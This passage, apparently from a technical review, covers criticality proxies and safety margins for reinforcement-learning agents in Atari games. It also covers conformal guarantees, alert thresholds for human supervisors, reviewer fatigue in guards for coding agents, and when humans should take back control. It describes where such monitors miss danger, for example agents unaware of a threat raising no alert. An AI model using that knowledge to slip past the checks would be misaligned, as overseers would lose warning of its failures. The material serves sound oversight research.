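Finally, a fair comparison would include states unlike those in the agent's training data. Grushin and colleagues tested moments from the agents' normal play, where the networks have had the most training. A tester could reach less familiar states by replacing some of the agent's earlier actions, since *Ranking Policy Decisions* notes that such runs visit states the policy does not usually encounter. The tester would then simulate true criticality in those states and report the results separately. If a measure is itself a trained model,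 the test should also include agents it has not learned from. Liu and colleagues' detector did worse on such agents than choosing frames at random.

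## How can an inaccurate measure still yield a safety margin?

The simulations in Pong and Beamrider showed that a proxy reading is a poor guide to how much random actions will reduce the score at one particular moment. But simulating many moments with about the same reading shows how large the loss usually is. If random actions reduced the score by less than half a point at 95% of those moments, half a point is a reasonable upper bound the next time that reading appears. Grushin and colleagues use such bounds to convert a proxy reading into a safety margin, the number of consecutive random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a tolerance chosen by the user.

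The tolerance, ζ (zeta), is in the task's units of reward. The safety margin at step t is:

safety margin(t, ζ) = the largest n for which true criticality(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ from 0 to n

The condition also covers every shorter disturbance, because true criticality does not always rise with n. If even one random action would reduce the reward too much, the margin is 0.

Finding the exact margin would require simulation, so the estimated margin replaces true criticality with its 95th percentile among moments with a similar proxy reading. Suppose these percentiles are as follows for one reading:

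| Random actions (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of true criticality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the margin is 2 random actions, because the bounds for one and two actions are within the tolerance and the bound for four is not. The margin falls to 0 at a tolerance of 0.1 and rises to 4 at a tolerance of 1. At a tolerance of 2, it is 8, although the agent might tolerate more random actions than were tested.

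The margin is roughly the number of mistakes the agent can tolerate. It slightly overstates that number, because a random action sometimes matches the policy's choice. With three available actions, on average only four of six random actions differ from the policy's choice.

### Building the table

The data are the moments described in the previous section, each with a proxy reading and a simulated loss for six values of n. Grushin and colleagues turn them into a table of margins as follows:

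1. Remove the 5% of moments with the highest readings.
2. For each n, plot the moments with the proxy on the horizontal axis and true criticality on the vertical axis. Replace each point with a small bell-shaped hill and add up the hills on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. This is called kernel density estimation.
3. Rescale each column of the grid so that its heights add up to 1. The column then gives an estimated probability for each size of loss at that reading.
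4. Find the 95th percentile of each column.
5. Go through the columns from the lowest reading to the highest. If a percentile is lower than the one before it, raise it to the same level.
6. For each reading and tolerance, store the largest tested n whose bound is within the tolerance, provided that the bounds for all smaller tested values are too.

This takes seconds once the simulations are finished. While the agent runs, a program only has to calculate the proxy and look up the margin.

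The width of the hills along each axis is:

width = standard deviation of the data × (number of moments)^(−1/6)

With 950 moments, this is about 0.32 standard deviations. Wider hills give each column more data but blur any sudden change.

The vertical width also limits how small a tolerance the table can handle. At the narrowest width in the study, 0.103, the 95th percentile would be 1.645 × 0.103 ≈ 0.17 even if every moment in a column had a loss of exactly 0, so any tolerance below that would give a margin of 0.

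The fifth step raises any percentile that is lower than an earlier one to the highest value before it, on the assumption that a higher reading never means less danger. For example, percentiles of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1 in four successive columns become 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.1. Pong with A3C needed this correction because true criticality did not rise steadily with the proxy. The correction can only raise a bound, so it never makes a margin larger.

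### How errors in the proxy change the margin

Suppose 100 moments have the same low reading. Random actions cause a loss of 0.1 at 96 of them and 2 at the other four, which are false negatives. Ignoring the smoothing, the 95th percentile is 0.1, which is within a user's tolerance of 0.5. If two more moments had a loss of 2, the percentile would rise to 2 and the margin would shrink for all 100 moments, including the 94 where the loss is still 0.1. The fifth step would then extend the higher bound to every higher reading.

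Frequent false negatives therefore make the table too cautious, which Grushin and colleagues take as a sign that the user needs a better proxy. Rare false negatives cause a different problem, because the table doesn't account for them. In the invented game from the previous section, only 2% of the moments with readings below 1 were critical. That is within the 5% that the bound allows, so the table would rate all these moments as safe. The bound would be correct, but a supervisor relying on it would miss the 71% of the game's critical moments that had readings below 1.

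Grushin and colleagues (2023) suggest that users who worry about false negatives could use the 99th percentile instead. In the invented game, this would shrink the margin whenever the reading is below 1, which is 97% of play.

False positives do less harm. If 40 of 100 moments with a high reading are harmless, the other 60 still determine the 95th percentile. The harmless moments get a small margin too, which may cause false alarms. If more than 95 of the 100 were harmless, the percentile would drop and no longer reflect the few dangerous ones. The fifth step keeps the bound from falling below its level at lower readings.

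If a proxy produced random numbers, every column of the table would have about the same distribution of losses, so the margin would be nearly the same at every reading. The bound would still hold at about 95% of moments, but the margins would not help a supervisor decide when to pay attention. An inaccurate proxy can therefore give a valid bound, though greater accuracy makes the margins differ more between safe and dangerous moments.

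### Gaps between the tested lengths

The tested values of n double from 1 to 32, so the table cannot give a margin of 3. If three random actions are within the tolerance and four are not, the table gives 2, which is slightly too cautious. The error is more serious if three random actions exceed the tolerance and four do not, because even a perfect proxy then leads to a margin of 4 when the true margin is 2.

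This can happen when the expected loss falls as n grows, as it did for the APE-X agent in Pong, where the bound for 32 actions was almost always lower than the bound for 16. A tolerance that allowed 16 random actions therefore nearly always allowed 32 as well, so the table goes from smaller margins straight to 32.

But no one simulated 17 to 31 random actions. If the loss peaks at 20, for instance, the table could give a margin of 32 even though the loss from 20 actions would exceed the tolerance. For an agent whose loss can fall as the number of random actions grows, Grushin and colleagues recommend testing more values, such as every n from 1 to 32, which would take more than five times as many simulations. They saw no such fall in Beamrider.

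### How often the bounds held

To check the bounds, Grushin and colleagues built the percentile curves from 800 of the 1,000 moments for each game and agent, excluding the 5% with the highest readings. They counted how often the simulated loss was within the bound at the other 200. Two games, two agents per game and six values of n gave 24 results.

Each result is reported as an error, equal to 0.95 minus the share of moments where the bound held. The errors ran from −0.050 to +0.020, so the bounds held at 93% to 100% of moments. The share was below 95% in six of the 24 settings. The curves in this test lacked the correction that stops them from falling. That correction can only raise the bounds, so the finished tables should do at least as well.

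With 200 moments, chance alone causes a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015

The lowest result, 93%, is therefore no evidence that a bound is too low. The highest, 100%, is harder to attribute to chance, because a bound that really held 95% of the time would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of holding at all 200 moments. For one of the A3C agents, the share was above 95% at every n, so its margins were probably smaller than necessary. Grushin and colleagues suggest that the smoothing may be responsible. Most readings are low, and smoothing makes the columns for low readings also draw on moments with somewhat higher readings, where losses tend to be larger.

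They also calculated a rough theoretical limit on the error:

error ≤ 1.645 × √(β*(1 − β*) / D)

β* is the share of moments at which the bound really holds, and D is the number of moments that effectively contribute to one column. D was between 35 and 51, which gives limits of 0.08 to 0.10. On this calculation, the bound could hold at as few as 85% of moments. Grushin and colleagues consider the formula unreliable because it assumes evenly spread readings, among other things, and put more weight on the test with held-out moments. The formula does show why the 99th percentile would need more data. Of 40 moments, on average fewer than one lies above the 99th percentile, so the estimate would depend mostly on the shape of the hills.

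The 24 results pool moments with low and high readings, so they do not show whether the bounds hold at high readings, where a supervisor most needs them. If a bound held at 98% of the 180 moments with the lowest readings but at only 70% of the 20 with the highest, the combined result would still be about 95%.

The test also checked the bound for each n separately, but a margin depends on several bounds at once. A margin of 4 is correct only if the bounds for one, two and four random actions all hold. If each fails at 5% of moments and the failures never coincide, the margin is wrong at 15% of moments. The failures probably overlap a good deal, because a dangerous moment is likely to exceed more than one bound. Grushin and colleagues do not report how often the margins were correct.

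### What the margin leaves out

The method bounds only the expected loss, not the loss in a single run. The introduction to the 2023 paper describes the margin as the number of random actions that have only a 5% chance of impairing performance by more than the tolerance, which sounds like a limit on the loss in a single run.

Suppose that at every moment with a certain reading, one random action has a 20% chance of immediately losing the agent a point. The expected loss is 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.5 allows the action at all of these moments. But one time in five, the agent loses a full point, which is twice the tolerance. The difference between expected and actual loss matters most where accidents are rare but severe. For example, a 0.5% chance of losing 100 points has an expected loss of 0.5, which is equal to the tolerance.

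The table has no columns for the 5% of moments with the highest readings, which Grushin and colleagues removed. Such readings make up less than 5% of ordinary play, because most of the removed moments came from a sample chosen to include many high readings. In the held-out test's data, the removed moments included only 1 to 8 of the 400 chosen at random, depending on the game and agent. A deployed program still needs a rule for these readings. It could use the table's last column, as the held-out test did, or set the margin to 0, which is safer.

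The table records how one proxy related to one policy's losses in one environment. If a developer retrains the agent, the proxy's values and the losses can change, so the developer has to repeat the simulations. At the original study's pace, this would take almost two days per table in an Atari game. Grushin and colleagues leave open whether margins calculated in a simulator remain accurate in the real world.

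### Adding a guarantee with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, could replace the measured success rate with a guarantee. It uses separate calibration data to correct an estimate from any model, accurate or not, so that the result holds for a new case with at least a chosen probability. The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning any order of them is equally likely. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), the guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases.

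Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, developed a version that corrects percentile curves. Applied to criticality, it would work like this:

1. Fit the 95th percentile curve to one part of the data.
2. At each of m other moments, subtract the curve's value from the simulated loss. A positive difference means that the bound failed.
3. Sort the differences from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up.
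4. Add this difference to the whole curve.

With 200 calibration moments, the correction uses the 191st difference. In the setting where the bound held at 93% of the moments, it failed at 14, so the 191st difference is positive and the curve moves up. In the setting where the bound held at all 200, the curve moves down and the margins may grow. After the correction, the bound would have a 95% to 95.5% chance of holding at a new moment, provided no two differences are equal.

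This probability is an average over all the calibration samples a user might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how much the probability varies from sample to sample. For a 95% bound, the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 calibration moments and 0.7 with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 sufficient for most purposes.

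Not all the moments Grushin and colleagues collected would be suitable for calibration. Taking only one moment per episode helps, because neighbouring moments are similar. But half of the sample deliberately contains more high readings than ordinary play does, so the two are not exchangeable. Using only the randomly chosen half would solve this problem, but that half contains few high readings, and the guarantee could hold overall while failing for them.

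Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this weakness with a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one is right 90% of the time. In general, no method can guarantee the same accuracy for every input. A user can get a separate guarantee for low, middle and high readings by calibrating each range separately. Each range then needs at least 19 calibration moments for a 95% bound.

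A conformal method can also limit the share of dangerous situations that the system misses, which the margin table does not do. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied such a method to a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. A simulator predicts what will happen without a warning, and a formula turns the prediction into a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. The method calibrates the alarm threshold using only situations that turned out to be unsafe, and about 20 of these are enough to keep the miss rate to 5%.

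The guarantee holds no matter how poor the score is. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, worse scores caused more false alarms but no more misses. In the invented game, if the proxy gives no further information among readings below 1, limiting misses to 5% of critical moments would require raising an alarm at about 93% of all moments.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to each situation separately, so failures may come in clusters. This matters little to a driver who will probably never have more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have several warnings fail at the same time.

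Some conformal methods give guarantees over longer periods than a single moment. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits the share of whole runs in which a robot reaches an error without a warning. If 20% of runs become unsafe and the user accepts an unwarned error in 1% of all runs, the system can miss at most 5% of the unsafe ones. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts its bound while the system runs. This controls the average error rate over a long period but does not guarantee safety at any particular time.

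*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) tested a warning system for pilots, and the share of missed failures stayed below the chosen limit. A score based on the predicted value of a flight measurement worked better than one based on its current value, which supports using predictions in the score.

### Margins for an agent with a world model

A proxy can look ahead if the agent has learned to predict the effects of its actions. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, built a margin table for such an agent in Beamrider. They based it on MuZero, a method in which the agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how its situation and rewards will change after each action. The agent can therefore compare sequences of actions without running the game. The proxy uses the agent's own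 estimates:

proxy = expected reward under the policy − expected reward after the worst single wrong step

This is close to the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. It covers only one wrong step, and Woods and colleagues expect better formulas exist for margins of several steps.

Rewards are measured in game points, so the tolerance is also in points, discounted for delay. A fairly skilled agent can expect a discounted total between 0 and 800. The table below shows four scenes from the game, with the tolerance a user would have to accept for a margin of 4 or 16.

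| Scene | Proxy | Preferred move | Tolerance for a margin of 4 | Tolerance for a margin of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No immediate threat | 2.95 | Left, 52% | 101 | 184 |
| Obstacle between the grid lines | 20.87 | Left, 98% | 172 | 374 |
| Obstacle approaching from the left | 23.4 | Right, 97% | 220 | 440 |
| Obstacle approaching from the right | 28.7 | Left, 99.9% | 326 | 504 |

A user who accepts an expected loss of 200 points would get a margin of at least 16 in the first scene and at least 4 in the second, but less than 4 in the other two. The proxy alone would not have been enough to work out these margins, because it is almost ten times as high in the last scene as in the first, while the tolerance needed for four random actions is only about three times as high.

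The first scene also shows how conservative the bound can be. The agent estimates that the worst single step would lose about 3 points, but the table allows four random actions only if the user accepts a loss of 101 points. Later random actions may do more damage than the first, the agent may underestimate the danger, and the 95th percentile reflects the worst of the moments with similar readings.

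Woods and colleagues also address the difference between an expected loss and the loss in a single run. Their agent estimates a distribution of future rewards, so a user can see, for example, that there is some chance of losing the game and receiving no further reward. The margins still use only the expected loss.

These scenes are case studies. Woods and colleagues do not report how often the bounds held for this agent, and they leave trials with users to future work. The scenes also come from the lower part of the proxy's range. Another example in the paper has a reading of 152.65, more than five times the highest in the table.

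## Do the measures warn of real failures in time for a human to act?

The bounds in the previous section limit the damage from random actions, but a supervisor also needs to know whether a measure gives warning when the agent is about to fail through its own actions. Grushin and colleagues examined this in Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots down enemy ships. Over 100 episodes, they compared the proxy reading just before the agent's death with all readings from those episodes. The reading before death was in the top 5% of all readings in 47% of cases with A3C and 22% with APE-X.

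If the proxy were unrelated to danger, only about 5% of deaths would follow a reading in the top 5%. The actual shares are 47% for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent. With 100 deaths per agent, the standard errors would be about 5 and 4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Still, 53% of the A3C agent's deaths and 78% of the APE-X agent's came without such a reading.

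Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. This is a conjecture, because no one intervened in the test. The person would have to notice the alert, work out a better action and take over in time. Even then, the agent might lose the rescued ship moments later. Grushin and colleagues leave a study with human operators to future work.

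### How many alerts would precede a death?

The 47% is the share of deaths that follow a high reading. The share of high readings that precede a death is much smaller. For example, if an episode has 5,000 steps and three deaths, and the program flags the 5% of steps with the highest readings, it would flag 250 steps.

| | A3C | APE-X | Proxy that flags every death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps | 250 | 250 | 250 |
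| Average number of deaths with a flag one step before | 1.41 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Share of flagged steps directly before a death | 0.56% | 0.26% | 1.2% |

With either agent, under 1% of the flagged steps would come directly before a death. This low share does not show that the proxy is poor, because deaths are so rare that even a proxy that flagged every one would only reach 1.2%. Many of the other flagged steps may be real dangers that the agent handled well. Some may not be dangers, since a high reading can also mean that the agent has a good chance to score.

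A supervisor would probably receive fewer than 250 separate alerts, since high readings are likely to come in runs. If the 250 steps formed 25 runs of ten, and each flagged death ended a different run, about 6% of the A3C agent's alerts would end in a death, but the rest would still take up the supervisor's attention.

### Margins in the last four steps

Grushin and colleagues also recorded the safety margin at one, two and four steps before death. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for two tolerances.

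| Tolerance | Agent | Four steps before | Two steps before | One step before | Average over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.99 ± 0.73 | 0.50 ± 0.87 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.86 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.82 ± 0.38 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.53 ± 0.50 | 3.09 ± 2.68 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.50 ± 2.23 | 2.50 ± 0.87 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 4.72 ± 2.50 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 3.42 ± 2.66 | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 2.48 ± 1.75 | 9.20 ± 5.24 |

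With APE-X, the margin four steps before death is close to the average (0.99 against 0.97 at a tolerance of 0.5, and 4.50 against 4.72 at a tolerance of 1). The warning therefore appears only in the last two or three steps. With A3C, the margin is already well below average four steps before death. It may fall even earlier, but the test does not cover those steps.

The A3C margins also do not shrink steadily before death. At both tolerances, they are slightly larger two steps before death than four steps before, so a supervisor should not read a margin as the time left before failure.

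The same paper's abstract gives the 47% result in terms of margins, with the lowest 5% of safety margins containing 47% of the A3C agent's losses. The table supports this version, because a margin of 0 before 47% of deaths and 1 before the other 53% would give its mean of 0.53 and standard deviation of 0.50.

For APE-X, the two versions would differ greatly. At a tolerance of 0.5, its margin was 0 before every death, but only 22% of those readings were in the top 5%. An alarm that sounded whenever the margin was 0 would have warned of every death one step ahead, but it would also have sounded during much more than 5% of the game. If no margin was above 2 and the spread in the last column is across single steps, the margin was 0 at nearly 40% of all steps.

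These averages warrant caution for two reasons. First, a standard deviation of 0 means the margin was the same before every death, perhaps because many of the deaths happened in much the same way. If so, 100 episodes provide less evidence than 100 independent tests would. Second, the data behind the margin table exclude the last 32 steps of each episode, so the table contains no simulated moments from just before an agent's final death.

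A step's length in seconds depends on the frame skip, the number of video frames for which the game repeats each action. Two common software libraries, Stable-Baselines3 (documented in *Atari Wrappers*) and Gymnasium, use four frames by default. Grushin and colleagues used a third library, RLlib, probably with the same setting. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so a four-frame step lasts about 0.07 seconds. Two steps take 0.13 seconds and four take 0.27 seconds.

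A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and choosing the right move takes longer. At normal speed, nobody could save the ship with two steps' warning. Someone who needs two seconds to respond would need 30 steps' warning. Reaction time matters less for a system that can stop safely and wait for an answer, but a ship under fire or a truck in traffic may not be able to.

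### When the agent's own action is the fatal one

The Beamrider result is puzzling because a good proxy should be low when the agent is about to destroy its ship. Random actions can hardly make things worse at that point, so true criticality is low, as it was for the flawed Pong agent described earlier. Yet the proxy was very high for 47% of the A3C agent's deaths.

Grushin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's training. The agent took the fatal action because that action had been beneficial in similar scenes. In those scenes, its policy was close to optimal and a wrong move had serious consequences, so the network learned to separate the best action from the worst by a wide gap. The network produces the same wide gap in the new scene, so the proxy is high and correctly indicates that the choice matters, even though the agent now prefers the wrong action.

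The table below shows this for an invented scene with an approaching obstacle. Moving left saves the ship and gives a return of 9, while staying or moving right gives 0. In the last row, the obstacle is so close that no action can save the ship.

| Agent | Estimated Q-values (left, stay, right) | Action | Q-value range | True criticality for n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9, 0, 0 | Left | 9 | 6 |
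| Mistaken, but senses the danger | 0, 0, 9 | Right | 9 | −3 |
| Unaware of the danger | 9, 9, 9.1 | Right | 0.1 | −3 |
| Too late to act | 0, 0, 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor would receive the same alert for the correct agent and the mistaken one. Under the definition of true criticality, the mistaken agent's reading is a false positive, even though a supervisor would want that alert. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that this is confusing and propose looking for a definition that avoids it.

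The unaware agent is more dangerous because it raises no alert. The proxy can only warn of dangers that the network has learned, and this network has not learned that the obstacle matters, so all three estimates are nearly equal. The self-driving car described earlier has the same problem, because its policy does not treat stopping at a red light as critical.

The deaths without a high reading could belong to either of the last two rows. When it is too late to act, a low reading is correct, and the useful warning would have come earlier. The test cannot separate these cases because it uses fixed distances from death instead of the last moment when the agent could have saved itself. A tester could find that moment by rewinding the game one step at a time and trying other actions until one saves the ship. Comparing the proxy's readings with that moment would show how many deaths the proxy misses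 and how much time its warnings leave for a human to act.

Huang and colleagues give almost the opposite advice about when to take over. In their scheme, a person first checks that the policy acts correctly in states where the proxy is high. While the policy is running, if she considers a state critical, she should trust the policy when the proxy is high and take control at once when it is low.

The two approaches suit different supervisors. The advice from Huang and colleagues requires someone who is already watching and can judge the danger herself. An alert at high readings helps someone who is busy with another vehicle decide when to look. But that supervisor would get no alert if the agent were unaware of the danger, so she would still need other checks, such as looking occasionally when readings are low.

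### When is a call worth its cost?

A high reading cannot tell a supervisor whether the agent will make a mistake. To decide whether to call a person, a program needs to weigh the chance of an error against the cost of the interruption. Let p be the probability that the agent is about to make an error, L the loss this error would cause, q the probability that the person prevents it, and k the cost of the call:

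expected cost without a call = pL

expected cost with a call = p(1 − q)L + k

The call is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first, which gives:

p × qL > k

The program should call when the probability of an error times the loss averted exceeds the cost of the call. The next table applies this rule to three invented moments with a call cost of 1.

| Moment | Loss averted | Probability of error | Product | Call? |
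|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap the agent has passed many times | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | No |
| Obstacle of an unfamiliar kind | 20 | 10% | 2 | Yes |
| Open space, agent undecided | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 | No |

Criticality alone would rank the narrow gap highest, though the agent hardly ever fails there, and uncertainty alone would rank the open space highest, though an error there does almost no harm. Only the product of the two ranks the unfamiliar obstacle highest. If the program had a fixed number of calls instead of a penalty for each call, it would rank the moments by this product and call at the highest ones.

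The rule can use true criticality if the agent's errors resemble random actions. If an agent takes a uniformly random action with probability p and otherwise follows its policy, its expected loss is p times the true criticality for n = 1. But real errors are seldom uniform, and a proxy such as the log-probability range isn't in units of reward. The program would first have to convert the proxy's value into an expected loss, for example by using the simulations behind the margin table.

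The rule also assumes that calling a person never makes things worse. Suppose the person at the unfamiliar obstacle corrects every mistake, but also turns one in ten of the agent's correct actions into an equally harmful error. The benefit is still 0.10 × 20 = 2, but the harm is 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.8. The net benefit of 0.2 is less than the cost of the call, so the program should not call.

An uncertainty estimate can provide the probability of an error. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan and Taylor (2022) used a second neural network to measure a student agent's uncertainty, and let the student ask its teacher for advice only when it was uncertain. Such an estimate could trigger an alert in unfamiliar states where the Q-values are all nearly equal, as they are for the unaware agent.

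But a poor uncertainty estimate can also remove useful alerts. For the mistaken agent in the earlier table, a softmax over the Q-values at a temperature of 1 gives a 99.98% probability of moving right. If the program used the remaining 0.02% as p, the chance of an error, then p times the Q-value range would be about 0.002 and the program would not call anyone, although the range alone would have raised an alert. The estimate of p should therefore come from a source other than the agent's own confidence, such as its past failures in similar states.

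The penalty for a missed error strongly affects the result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) sets such penalties for a guard, a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. The penalty is 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. Sending the reviewer either a safe action or one that should have been blocked carries a penalty of 1.

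With these numbers, the guard's threshold for asking depends heavily on which kinds of action it is choosing between. Suppose an action is either safe or should be blocked, with probability p that it should be blocked. Letting it through has an expected penalty of 50p and asking has a penalty of 1, so the guard should ask when p exceeds 2%. If the action is instead either safe or in need of approval, with probability p that it needs approval, the expected penalties are 5p for letting it through and 1 − p for asking, so the threshold is about 17%. On Turan's difficult test set, the guard's scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that asking about almost everything gave the lowest expected penalty. Turan notes that a smaller penalty for missing the worst actions would change this.

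### Spending a limited amount of advice

An early experiment by Torrey and Taylor, published in 2013, shows the value of combining importance with the chance of an error. A trained teacher agent watched a student agent learn Pac-Man or Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher could suggest an action 1,000 times in Pac-Man, which is about half the number of steps in a single well-played episode, and 100 times in Mountain Car. They compared four ways to spend this budget:

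- **Early advising** gives all the advice at the start of training.
- **Importance advising** waits for states where the teacher's Q-value range exceeds a threshold.
- **Mistake correcting** also requires the student to announce its action first, and gives advice only if the teacher would act differently.
- **Predictive advising** replaces the announcement with the teacher's own prediction of what the student will do.

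In Pac-Man, when teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, and mistake correcting was consistently better than importance advising. The teacher wastes advice at an important moment if the student would have made the right move anyway, much as a supervisor wastes attention on the narrow gap in the table above.

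Predicting mistakes worked almost as well when the predictions were accurate. In these Pac-Man experiments, the teacher correctly predicted 79% to 86% of its student's actions, and predictive advising beat importance advising. When the student used a different, simpler description of the game, accuracy could fall to 61%, and predictive advising then did slightly worse than importance advising, which uses no estimate of the student's mistakes. In Mountain Car, where accuracy was only about 44% to 59%, predictive advising had no clear advantage.

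The teacher calculated importance from its own fully trained Q-values, not the student's. Torrey and Taylor credit the Q-value range to Clouse, who used a learner's own values to estimate its confidence, but they consider the teacher's values a better guide to importance. A supervisor who uses the agent's own network has no independent estimate of importance.

The experiment measured how quickly students learned and did not count the failures that advice prevented. Both teacher and student were programs with simple linear Q-functions. The results use the best of ten thresholds for each pair, which favours the methods that have a threshold. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists importance advising and mistake correction among the established teaching strategies.

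### Would people take over at the right moments?

In 2018, Huang and colleagues ran two user studies that tested people's decisions instead of an agent's. In the Pong study described earlier, participants either saw a set of states that a policy treats as critical or were told only that it wins 95% of its games. They then said whether they would take control in each of the six positions.

People mostly chose to take over in the two critical positions and left the policy alone in the others, but they chose to take over even when it was unnecessary. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar critical states still chose to take control, a somewhat smaller share than among people who had seen only the win rate. An alert could therefore be correct about the danger and still lead to a needless takeover.

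Visible mistakes had the strongest effect. When the set included a critical state where the policy chose the wrong action, people trusted the policy significantly less and were less willing to use it. They also took control more often in some positions, including one that was only slightly critical.

In the second study, 60 participants learned about two policies for steering a car on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed about once every 640 steps, and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Each participant learned about both policies from either critical states, randomly chosen states, or a one-minute recording.

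Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, which suggests that critical states can help people tell apart two policies with similar crash rates. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. They also chose to take control less often overall.

These results have historical value, but they do not show that people can prevent failures. Participants answered questions about selected scenes and never had to take over a moving car. The studies tested whether participants wanted to intervene in the right places, but not whether they would have reacted in time or steered better than the policy.

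### A reviewer who gets tired

Each call can also make the reviewer less reliable at the next one. Turan modelled this with a formula for the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to its capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches that minimum after 65 reviews, and from then on the reviewer misses four out of five dangerous actions.

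Turan applied the formula to a guard's risk scores for 125 actions by a coding agent. Dangerous actions go through without review if the guard sends too few actions to a human reviewer, and a tired reviewer approves them if it sends too many. The next table gives the share of dangerous actions that get through when the guard sends actions for review at the best rate and when it sends every action.

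| Capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse at all three capacities. Only the guard's scores were measured, and they are compared with labels that one person assigned by judgement. The fatigue curve is assumed and includes no recovery during breaks, and Turan says the result follows from that assumption. A separate test of whether reviewers agree on what is risky used language models in place of human reviewers. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about real people.

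The model still shows that the simple rule for asking is incomplete, because the probability q that the person prevents an error depends on how many calls came before, and the penalty k for asking should include the attention that later calls will need. In the 5,000-step Beamrider example, 25 alerts in about five and a half minutes would mean one every 13 seconds. At that rate, a program should raise its threshold as the alerts add up, or bring in a second person.

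### Taking control for longer than one decision

The rule so far treats each call separately, but errors may come in clusters. A supervisor might then need to stay in control for a while instead of correcting one action. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, studied this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

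current incident rate = normal rate + the remaining effects of past incidents

For example, suppose the normal rate is one incident per hour, and each incident adds two per hour, an increase that halves every 20 minutes. The rate is three per hour right after an incident, two after 20 minutes and 1.25 after an hour. Because this estimate of the chance of an error does not depend on the agent's own confidence, it can rise even when the agent is confidently wrong.

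Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones, using two datasets of real records. The first contained sessions of coding agents, with 52 incidents in the 78 sessions held out for testing. The second contained 9,017 decisions by agents in multi-step tasks, including 270 failures. In both, a model with incident history predicted the held-out data better than a similar model without it, and the 90% intervals for the improvement excluded zero. They call the analysis exploratory because the labels in the first dataset are provisional and they had already tried other versions of the model.

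The decisions about when to take over come from a simulator instead. The simulator assumes that human checking reduces the spread of errors. A program learned when to switch between human and autonomous control by maximizing a score that combines project quality with penalties for human work, handovers and unstable results. When it started under autonomous control, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. When it started under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in control throughout.

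How long the person should stay in control depended heavily on the assumed tendency of errors to cause more errors and the assumed fixed cost of human work. In runs that began under autonomous control, Yan and colleagues found that the person was in control 0.9% of the time when that tendency was set at half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength. Raising the fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level reduced the share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company would have to measure both quantities in its own system before using such a policy.

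The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident without delay. But the program sets a rate of switching, not an exact moment. At two switches per minute, the average wait is 30 seconds, with a 14% chance of waiting more than a minute. Yan and colleagues note that critical incidents may require an immediate override, which their model does not include.

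## How is criticality measured for language-model agents?

A language-model agent reasons and calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token counted as an action, applying the definition of criticality used for games would mean replacing the next n tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. Nearly all of these tokens would be gibberish in context, so the result would show how well the model copes with corrupted text, not which of its decisions matter.

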